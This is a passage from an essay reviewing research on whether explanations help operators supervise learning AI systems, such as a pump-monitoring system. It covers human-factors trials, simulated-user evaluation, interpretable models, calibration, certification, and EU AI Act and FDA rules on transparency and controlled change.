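The pilots had to divert aircraft to other airports, and a planning program recommended where each should land. When the program showed more of its reasoning, the pilots checked its plans less. The display may have saved them unnecessary work, as a good display should, or it may merely have reassured them, like the chart in the previous section. To tell which, researchers would need to know how many bad plans the pilots accepted, as well as how often they checked.

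Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report the most realistic process-control trials, three experiments in which licensed crews ran a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. The first two covered automatic equipment in individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and interlocks (devices that block unsafe actions). The more transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the relevant component, and in the second experiment the crews also heard spoken messages about it.

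With these displays, crews responded faster to disturbances, noticed more deviations, achieved more of their goals and found the work less complex. In the second experiment they also rated their own situation awareness higher, but only when the messages included both the equipment that had failed and the reason for the failure. This is some of the best evidence that giving reasons can help working operators.

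In the third experiment, a single automated system took over the operating procedures for the whole plant and started it up from cold. Extra screens showed the system's current step, past actions and alerts. Most of the benefits disappeared. Crews with the extra screens achieved no more of their goals than crews without them, and they detected fewer deviations and made fewer checks. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews couldn't watch the plant and the automated system at the same time, and that the extra screens drew attention away from the plant.

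Between the second experiment and the third, the automation became an agent that ran the whole plant, and the information about it moved to separate screens. It isn't certain which change caused the problem. A vendor could cheaply address the separate screens by putting the explanation for pump 2 beside the readings for pump 2, but that won't be enough if the real cause is the change in the automation.

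The first two experiments also tested interlocks, the kind of automation that least needs explaining. An interlock follows logic written by an engineer, so its display can show the exact condition that triggered it, and that explanation will still be correct next year. Operators have neither advantage with a neural network that the vendor retrains every spring.

MAHALO, a European air traffic control project, built and tested a program that had actually learned. The program detects when two aircraft will pass too close to each other and proposes a way to separate them. SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European air traffic research partnership that funded the project, reports that the program learned from controllers' own performance and strategies, and that Italian and Swedish controllers then tested it in real-time simulations. *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, the project's guidelines,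 reports that 35 working controllers took part.

The researchers varied how closely the proposals resembled the controller's own habits and how the display presented them. The proposals came from a model of that particular controller, a model of the group's average behaviour, or a model optimised without regard to anyone's style. The display showed a plain line for the proposed course, a fuller diagram, or the diagram with a written explanation.

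If a system solves problems the way the controller does, she can predict it without an explanation by asking herself what she would do. But if she tends to misjudge one kind of conflict, a program that has learned from her may misjudge it too, and its mistake will seem natural to her. At the pumping station, a system trained on the operator's own decisions would be a poor check on them, and the operator on the next shift might find it baffling.

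The measures in MAHALO included acceptance, agreement, workload and the controllers' comments, according to CORDIS, the European Union's service for research results. CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* reports that the controllers were open to using the system but reluctant to base decisions on its output without inspecting it first. That caution is healthy in people responsible for aircraft. It also means that a low acceptance rate wouldn't be a failure if controllers were rejecting the right proposals.

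*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, reports an experiment with a third group of professionals, ship navigators. The 34 participants interpreted the displays of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in this setting affected situation awareness and task performance but not workload. Interpreting a display is only part of the job, though. A navigator may correctly read that the system will turn to starboard and still not take over in time when the turn is a mistake.

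Many studies use students because professionals are expensive and hard to recruit, and sometimes this is reasonable. *Novices as models of expert operators* reports research at a test facility of the US nuclear regulator, where simplified versions of a control-room task put comparable mental demands on students and operators. The researchers conclude that students can help identify safety problems related to workload.

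The same reasoning doesn't extend to judging whether an explanation is wrong. An operator who has worked many hot nights in the pump room can compare a chart that gives temperature as the cause with what she remembers, so she may catch errors that students, who lack that experience, miss. She may also reject good advice that contradicts her experience, as with the suppressor sensor that Haufe and colleagues describe. Results from students could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well operators judge explanations, and correcting for that requires testing some operators.

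### Choosing what to measure

DARPA's programme on explainable AI had to deal with these problems early, because its sponsors wanted evidence that explanations worked for users. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the programme, advises AI researchers to describe their experiments as fully as psychologists do, including the instructions, participants, measures and control group. These details can decide the result. A report that gave only the accuracy of two groups, for example, would leave out Hase and Bansal's precautions.

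Mueller and colleagues also warn that an experiment can itself make participants explain the system to themselves. An operator who has to predict the advice on 30 nights and learns the answer each time will start forming theories about it, with or without a chart. The control group in such a trial may therefore come up with some fairly good explanations without any from the researchers. The trial could then underestimate how much a chart helps someone who would otherwise have paid little attention. On a real shift, the operator doesn't have to form those theories or do anything else the experiment required.

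Ratings are the easiest measure to collect and the least informative. In the drone trial, the conversation got slightly better ratings than the dashboard, but people using it resisted fewer errors. Hase and Bansal found no detectable link between ratings and how well people predicted the model's behavior. Ratings can still help identify displays that annoy operators so much that they will ignore them or switch them off.

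An interface's pleasant manner is less likely to improve people's answers to comprehension questions, but much depends on whether the experimenter scores their understanding or they rate it themselves. The two common measures of situation awareness differ in this way. In SAGAT, the experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the screens and asks factual questions about the situation. In SART, people rate their own awareness afterwards. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an experiment that used both, in which transparency improved the SAGAT scores but not the SART ratings. They suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. The nuclear crews' higher awareness in the second experiment was a SART result, so it is weaker evidence than their faster responses.

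Prediction tests address the operator's second question, which is what the system will advise next. Mueller and colleagues recommend combining these tests with interviews about how people think the system works. This is wise because Anderson and colleagues found that people could describe an agent well and still predict it badly. Buçinca and colleagues titled a 2020 paper *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems*. A proxy task stands in for the real job, and predicting the system's output is a common example. An operator who knows that the system will advise a stop must still decide whether to stop the pump. But prediction is also part of her real job, because she has to plan the night around what the system will do. A prediction test misleads only if the vendor presents it as proof that she will make better decisions.

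Mueller and colleagues want researchers studying decisions to evaluate the person and the machine as one working system. In the drone trial, people using the dashboard scored 12 points higher than people who saw only the verdict, but four points higher than the model alone, a difference that could be chance. An employer needs the first comparison to choose between displays and the second to decide whether to have a person check the alerts at all.

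Workload is worth measuring because a display that helps when things are quiet may overwhelm the operator during an incident. Most of the 17 experiments that measured workload found no increase. But operators may also find the job easier because they are accepting the system's output without checking it, so studies that measure workload should also count missed errors.

### Simulated users

Testing every possible display on people would cost too much, so researchers usually pick a few explanation methods, often just the popular ones. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, propose screening the candidates first with simulated users, a method they call SimEvals. For the operator's question about what happens when the load rises, it would work like this:

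1. Collect many cases. For each one, record exactly what a person would see, such as the readings, the score and a LIME chart, together with the right answer to the question "would the score go up if the load went up?"
2. Train a small machine-learning model to give the right answer from what is on the screen. This model is the simulated user.
3. Test it on new cases, then repeat the whole process with SHAP charts, and with no charts.

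If a simulated user can't learn to answer a question from SHAP charts after a thousand examples, the charts probably don't contain the information needed, and there is little point in paying people to try the same task.

Chen, Johnson and colleagues compared simulated users with crowd workers on a question very close to this one. For each kind of explanation, 20 crowd workers practised on 15 cases with feedback and then answered 15 more without it. A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up a separate curve for each input, and these curves serve as its explanation.

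| What was on the screen | Simulated user, 16 examples | Simulated user, 1,000 examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.5% | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 52.5% | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| GAM | 53.5% | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| No explanation | 55.6% | 60.3% | 48.6% |

The simulated users did best with LIME, which was also the only explanation that helped people. This fits the finding by Bilodeau and colleagues that LIME can show the direction of a small change in tabular data where SHAP often can't. In another test, where the task was to notice that somebody had filled gaps in the training data with an average value, SHAP and GAM helped both simulated users and people more than LIME did. No method was best for both tasks, so a vendor has to decide which of the operator's questions a chart is for before choosing a method.

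But the simulated users were far better than people at using what they were given. With LIME, people scored 25 points lower than a simulated user that had seen about as many examples. Results varied a lot between individuals, and the researchers think many people learned to read the chart while others never did. Chen, Johnson and colleagues therefore warn against using simulated scores to forecast human accuracy or paying attention to small differences between them. They deliberately left cognitive biases and screen layout out of the simulation.

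The simulated user and people differ more seriously in the SHAP row. After training on 1,000 examples, the simulated user did slightly better with SHAP than without an explanation. People using SHAP scored 41.4%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing, though not significantly different from the score of people who had no explanation. A trained model can learn to ignore a number that doesn't help, but people may assume that a positive value means "more of this raises the score" and be wrong more often than if they had guessed. SimEvals can show that an explanation lacks the necessary information, but not that people will draw the wrong conclusion from it.

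Simulated users will also exploit any clue that gives the answer away. Chen, Johnson and colleagues repeated Hase and Bansal's prediction test, and their simulated users were right 100% of the time with LIME and 1,000 examples. Unlike the people in Hase and Bansal's forward test, these users saw the explanation of the case they had to predict, so part of their score may come from reading the answer from the explanation. The score is also only loosely comparable with the human figure for LIME, 81.9%, which seems to combine Hase and Bansal's two kinds of test.

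Language models can also simulate readers, and their results can differ just as much from those of real users. In Hong and Roth's first study, explanations helped language-model judges far more than they helped students. Simulated users can help rule out hopeless displays before a trial, but a vendor shouldn't offer their scores as a substitute for the trial.

### Trials that end before the system changes

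All these trials were short compared with an operator's career, because wrong recommendations are rare in normal operation and a trial needs many of them. Suppose the pump system advises one shutdown a week and is wrong one time in ten, so the operator sees about five wrong recommendations a year. If a new chart lowers her RSR from 70% to 40%, as in the previous section's example, a trial with the usual statistical standards would need around 40 wrong recommendations with the chart and 40 without it to detect the change reliably. At one station, that would take roughly eight years for each display.

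Researchers get round this by using simulators and supplying plenty of errors. In the drone trial, six verdicts in 20 were wrong. But someone who meets an error every few minutes has good reason to stay alert. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe what human-factors researchers call the automation conundrum, which is that the more reliable a system becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice when it needs help. A laboratory trial full of errors may therefore overestimate how well the operator would do in her eleventh quiet week. Several stations could finish a trial on real cases sooner by pooling them, but if each copy of the system learns from its own pumps, the stations would gradually be testing different systems.

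A system that learns would also change within eight years, and probably within one. Few trials include such a change. MAHALO's program learned from the controllers in a first phase, and the researchers tested it in a second. The experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Wang and Yin did include an update, but their participants had used the old version only for a number of rounds rather than for months.

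This leaves an important disagreement about displays unresolved. The National Academies committee reports that some researchers want more real-time information for systems that learn, because operators' mental models will often be out of date. Others reply that operators under pressure have no attention to spare and should learn about the system in training beforehand or in reviews afterwards. A useful trial would give one group of operators a level 3 forecast on the screen and another group a briefing after each update. It would test their predictions just before an update, on the first night after it and a month later. If the briefing worked, the briefed group should do well on the first night. If people forget briefings as quickly as Hase and Bansal's participants seemed to forget examples, that group's advantage would be gone within the month.

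One result from the SimEvals research hints at which knowledge might stay useful after an update. In the test on raising an input, the cases could come from different underlying models, so that nobody could succeed by memorising how one model behaves. People with LIME charts still got 69.4% right, because "a positive weight means that a little more of this raises the score" tends to hold across models. An operator who has learned to read such a chart may keep that skill when the vendor installs a new version, but her knowledge that the system overreacts just after a pump starts could become wrong.

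## What besides explanation can justify an operator's trust?

An operator may have good reason to follow a system's advice even if nobody can explain how the system produced it. She may know from long experience how it behaves, or have a record of how often it is right. The vendor could also give her a model simple enough to read, or one that warns her when its advice is likely to be unreliable. All of these are harder to maintain when the system keeps learning.

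### Knowing a system as a handler knows a dog

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations mainly help the engineers who design a system and find its faults. The soldiers who use it need to know when it will and won't work. They can learn this by training with it, as they do with other equipment, without learning why it behaves as it does.

Nobody can list in advance every move a drone will make while mapping an unknown tunnel, because nobody knows what it will find. Wood points out that the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnel. The relevant test is whether somebody can predict how the drone will act in a given situation. Similarly, the pump operator can't know what the readings will be at six o'clock, but she may know what the system will advise if the load rises.

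Wood compares an opaque system to a combat dog. The handler can't inspect the dog's mind but can usually tell when it is about to misbehave. An animal psychologist might understand dogs much better and still predict this dog less well. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, and knows which mean Buddy should go on the lead. A written guide would be little use to a stranger, because "faster and more frantic" means nothing to somebody who has never seen Buddy sniff normally. An experienced operator might likewise recognise a harmless flicker in the score without being able to describe it to the person on the next shift.

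Wood also thinks explanations could weaken this kind of teamwork. Commanders might assume that anyone who can read the explanations can run the system, or that training on one system is enough for another. But an explanation short enough to read in combat will probably leave out subtle factors that an experienced handler notices. Wood also describes a failure that explanation would not have prevented. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. He attributes the disaster to overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication between units, rather than to any mystery about how the system worked.

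But all this experience is of past behaviour, and learning can change how a system behaves. In a footnote, Wood limits his argument to systems that don't learn while in use, and accepts that such learning can make a system much less predictable. His argument therefore doesn't cover the systems operators most need an answer for.

Dogs learn too, but a handler is present for most of what a dog learns, and a dog doesn't acquire a whole new set of habits overnight. A vendor's update can change a pump system roughly that much at once. An operator might keep up with a system that changes slightly each day and gives her hundreds of outputs to learn from. She has much less chance of keeping up with one that recommends a shutdown once a week.

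Wood also argues by analogy rather than from experiment. In the study by Frost and colleagues, people who had watched only normal runs of an agent were nearly always wrong about what it would do starting from an unfamiliar room. So familiarity can mislead unless the training includes unusual conditions, as good training for dogs and soldiers does.

### A record of being right

Computational reliabilism is a more formal alternative to understanding. It holds that a system's demonstrated reliability can justify accepting its output. Hatherley quotes Durán and Formanek's 2018 definition for computer simulations, under which a belief is justified if a reliable simulation leads somebody to it.

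Accuracy is only part of what the theory's supporters mean by reliability. Durán and colleagues (2024) list three kinds of evidence:

- The system's design, coding and maintenance make it perform well.
- It draws on accepted scientific knowledge.
- It fits the wider goals of the communities that would have to accept it.

The second kind could be particularly useful at the pumping station. If the model uses a relationship between vibration and wear that bearing engineers already trust, the operator has some reason to expect good advice in conditions the station's log doesn't cover.

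The theory has a lot of common sense behind it. People use thermometers without understanding them, and if an operator ignored a system with an excellent record because she couldn't follow its reasoning, she would ruin some motors unnecessarily. But she needs to know which record applies to the decision she is making. Suppose 180 of the system's last 200 shutdown recommendations were right.

| When the advice came | Recommendations | Right | Share right |
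|---|---|---|---|
| Within ten minutes of a pump starting | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| At any other time | 180 | 172 | 96% |
| All | 200 | 180 | 90% |

The overall figure of 90% is misleading in both situations. The operator should use the figure for the situation she is in, but she could keep narrowing the group of cases, to pump 2, or to pump 2 on hot nights, until too few are left to learn anything from. Hatherley raises this objection to the theory and adds that there may be no obvious reason to prefer one grouping to another.

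The operator also needs new evidence after each change. Suppose the vendor installs a new version and she wants to be fairly sure that more than 90% of its recommendations are right. If exactly 90% were right, the chance of *n* correct recommendations in a row would be 0.9 to the power *n*. For that chance to fall below 5%,

$$0.9^{n} < 0.05 \quad\text{requires}\quad n \geq 29$$

A system that makes one recommendation a week would need more than half a year to get 29 right in a row. Even a version that was right 95% of the time would have a 23% chance of doing so. If the vendor updated the system every month, no version would be in service long enough to pass.

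Testing the new version on stored readings is much faster than waiting for it to build its own track record, and part of the old version's record can carry over. If the old version gave the right advice in 90% of the stored cases, and the two versions give different advice in 4% of them, the new version must be right in at least 86%. The vendor can calculate this minimum without knowing the right answer in the cases where the versions differ. However, the minimum applies only to the stored cases, so it doesn't help with a new kind of sensor. A reliable model also doesn't guarantee good decisions, because an operator who has learned the old version's errors may miss the new ones.

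### A model simple enough to read

The vendor could use an interpretable model, which needs no separate explanation, instead of explaining an opaque one. Rudin argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that people should do this for high-stakes decisions. According to *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), Rudin would accept an opaque model for these only if somebody could prove that no interpretable model was equally accurate. Rudin thinks that in many cases interpretable models needn't be less accurate, though many writers assume they must be.

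Rudin gives an example of what can go wrong with the alternative. An image classifier produced two heat maps for a photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute. The maps were almost the same. A readable model can't have this problem, because the explanation is the model itself. An operator with such a model could work out its advice from the load she expects at six o'clock.

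That is a very good answer to her question about what the system will do next, but it may not help her tell when the system is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested both in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), in experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, which gave each fact about an apartment a fixed weight.

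The researchers varied whether the model used two facts (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and whether participants saw its weights. With one exception, the two models' rounded predictions were identical for every apartment. For each apartment in the main test, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

The last two apartments were unusual. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other, which the researchers invented, had three. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prices for both were far too high.

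The first experiment had 1,250 participants. The second repeated it with 750 new participants and lowered the prices to typical American levels. The table gives approximate differences, measured in standard deviations and calculated from the published test statistics.

| Comparison | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model: two visible weights against the other three versions | 0.9 better | 1.0 better |
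| Following the model on ordinary apartments: two visible weights against eight hidden ones | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Correcting the model on the three-bathroom apartment: visible weights against hidden ones | 0.2 worse | 0.3 worse |

People who could see two weights were much better at predicting the model's output, which is consistent with Rudin's argument. But they were slightly worse at correcting the model's mistake than people who couldn't see the weights, and they made worse estimates of the price of the two-bathroom apartment. People who had no model estimated that price better than people who had one.

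The later experiments suggest that the weights took up people's attention. In the third, participants estimated all the prices themselves before they knew there was a model, and people with visible weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of visible weights almost disappeared. Showing people more of the model could also make their judgments worse. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model, and they estimated the prices of ordinary apartments less accurately than the other groups with a model.

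The participants were members of the public judging one kind of error, and the harm was small, so the results don't refute Rudin. A readable model gives engineers a chance to find mistakes before release. Anyone who notices a weight of $350,000 per bathroom can ask what happens to a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. But the operator at the pumping station probably won't ask that at two in the morning. A warning about an unusual case helped the participants, and a vendor can add such warnings to an opaque model too.

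### Knowing when not to answer

Phillips and colleagues set out four principles in their report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The first three are that a system should provide explanations, that its audience should understand them, and that they should be accurate. The fourth, "knowledge limits", is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough in its output.

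An input can exceed a system's limits in two ways. It may be outside the system's domain, as when somebody gives a bird classifier a picture of an apple, or it may be of the right kind but too poor to judge, such as a blurred picture of a bird. The pump system should decline to give advice about a type of pump it has no data on, or when a faulty cable makes the readings jump about. The operator would then know that the decision was hers, without having to work this out from a chart.

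This depends on the system's confidence being calibrated, meaning that among all the cases to which it gives, say, a 15% chance of a fault, about 15% turn out to have one. A calibrated probability can be more useful to the operator than a reason because she can combine it with the costs of her two options. Let *p* be the chance of a fault, *M* the cost of a ruined motor and *S* the cost of stopping a healthy pump. If stopping the pump would prevent the damage, she should stop it when

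$$p \times M > (1 - p) \times S, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{S}{S + M}$$

If a ruined motor sets work back by the equivalent of 2,700 minutes and an unnecessary stop sets it back by 300, the operator should stop the pump whenever the chance of a fault is above 10%. At 15%, she should stop it even though there is probably nothing wrong.

The rule works only while the system stays calibrated. Suppose a new sensor reads too high, and faults now occur in only 5% of the cases the system puts at 15%. Stopping the pump then loses an expected 285 minutes, compared with 135 for letting it run, but the screen still shows 15%. Checking calibration takes at least as many known outcomes as checking reliability, because the vendor has to check each level of confidence separately. A model can also be calibrated on average but badly wrong for the half-hour after a pump starts. A system can fail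 to detect when it is outside its limits, since a loose sensor may produce readings that look ordinary.

Engineers can set some limits outside the model. A thermal switch can cut the power to a motor at a fixed temperature, and a separate program can prevent the system from holding more than one pump off at a time. The operator can rely on these limits as much after an update as before it, provided the learning system can't alter them. They reduce the damage from bad advice but don't improve the advice. A bearing can fail long before the motor gets hot enough to trip the switch, and engineers can set limits only against dangers they foresee.

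Strict limits also leave more cases to the operator. These cases are likely to be unusual, and she may have little practice judging them if the system handles everything else.

### Helping the operator judge for herself

Miller's *Explainable AI is dead, long live explainable AI!* (2023) proposes "evaluative AI", which gives people evidence for and against each option they are considering. It leaves the decision to them instead of recommending one and then defending it.

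At the pumping station, the operator might suspect a loose sensor. The system would show her that the pump's second vibration sensor reads normal, which supports her idea, and that the motor has been getting hotter for an hour, which counts against it. She could then ask for the evidence on a failing bearing. The screen shows no recommendation that she could accept out of habit. The apartment experiments give this approach some indirect support, because people with a readable model corrected its errors better when they had already formed their own view.

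Like cognitive forcing, this takes time that the operator may not have. She may also never think of the right possibility, or ask only about the one she already favours. The approach still involves some explanation, too. Somebody has to design a program that calculates how strongly a hot motor counts as evidence against a loose sensor, and if that program relies on a learned model, its evidence can be misleading or change after an update, as a chart can.

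### Certificates instead of reasons

In a February 2026 position paper calling for a move beyond explainable AI, Afroogh and colleagues mainly propose that experts check a system so that users don't need to. They compare AI to paracetamol, which doctors have used safely for decades without fully understanding how it works, because clinical trials showed that it worked. Experts would likewise test an AI system's outputs against established knowledge and real results, and certify the system for particular uses. Ordinary users would rely on those experts as patients rely on a pharmacist.

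One argument against relying on explanations is that they don't protect users well. In a study of 457 clinicians cited to support this, a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help the clinicians recognise the bias. That figure doesn't show that the explanations themselves did harm, because it doesn't compare them with the same biased advice given without explanations.

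Afroogh and colleagues' argument is stronger for systems in which several language models call on each other and on outside software in no fixed order. An explanation written afterwards will probably simplify what happened, and a fault may come from the way the parts interact. They recommend detailed monitoring, records that nobody can secretly alter, and rules that the software enforces while it runs.

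Relying on experts can cause delays, bring in the experts' own biases and give professional gatekeepers too much power. The comparison with paracetamol has a further weakness, because the drug stays the same after approval, while a certificate for a learning system covers only the version that the experts tested. At two in the morning, the operator may also be the only expert available to check the advice.

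Besides making people trust a system, explanations can help diagnose faults, as both Wood and Afroogh and colleagues accept. If a motor burns out, a chart suggesting that the model ignored one vibration sensor gives an engineer something to test, which an accuracy figure does not.

An explanation can also help someone contest a decision. If a bank has recorded a loan applicant's income wrongly, a certificate that its model is 95% accurate doesn't help her, but a statement that a higher income would have changed the decision might lead her to check the figure.

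Explanations contribute less to accountability than people sometimes assume. Investigators looking into the burnt-out motor would need to know which version was running, what readings it received, what it advised and what the operator did. A good log can record all of this without explaining the model's reasoning. The investigators would also need to know the cause if they had to decide whether the same failure could happen at other stations. Afroogh and colleagues' criticism is therefore much more persuasive about the chart on the operator's screen during an incident than about the investigation afterwards.

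### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes most of its detailed duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components in water supply, and the Act's preamble gives systems for monitoring water pressure as an example. The pump system might therefore qualify if its purpose is to protect the water supply and the people who depend on it, rather than just to reduce repair bills. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, including those in water supply, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain other EU safety laws.

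Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks, and any changes that the provider planned before the system's initial assessment. Information that helps to explain the output is required only "where applicable".

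Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of people's tendency to rely too much on automation. Article 26 requires the operator's employer to assign oversight to somebody with the necessary competence, training and authority, which is close to what Wood wants.

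Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. For systems that continue to learn in use, it also requires developers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the data the system later learns from. For example, if the pump system learned only from pumps it had advised stopping, its training data might never include the failures it had missed.

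The Act's clearest requirement to give reasons is in Article 86, which gives some people affected by a decision a right to an explanation of the AI's role in it. The article doesn't give operators this right, and it doesn't cover the systems listed under critical infrastructure, such as those in water supply.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with learning systems in medicine through predetermined change control plans. Normally, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to an approved device needs a new review. Since a change in the law in December 2022, it can instead submit a plan with the original application, and if the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again. The FDA's guidance divides a plan into three parts:

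1. A description of the planned changes, such as retraining the software on images from a new scanner.
2. A protocol for making them, including the data, the retraining method, the tests the new version must pass and the procedure for releasing it.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

The table compares what these rules require.

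| Rule | Reasons for an output | Predictability | Controlled change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Only where applicable | Yes, through stated accuracy, limits and risks | Users must receive a description of planned changes |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Not directly, but overseers must be able to interpret outputs | Yes, through knowledge of the system's abilities and limits | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | No | Yes, through consistent performance | In part, through control of feedback loops |
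| FDA change control plan | No | In part, through tests of each new version | Yes |

Both sets of rules therefore emphasize known limits and controlled change more than explanation. But a device can satisfy its change control plan and still surprise its users, because a new version may pass every test yet make mistakes in different cases from the old one. The AI Act also doesn't define "continue to learn", so a vendor could argue that a system with fixed parameters doesn't learn, even if stored notes about dismissed alarms change its advice.
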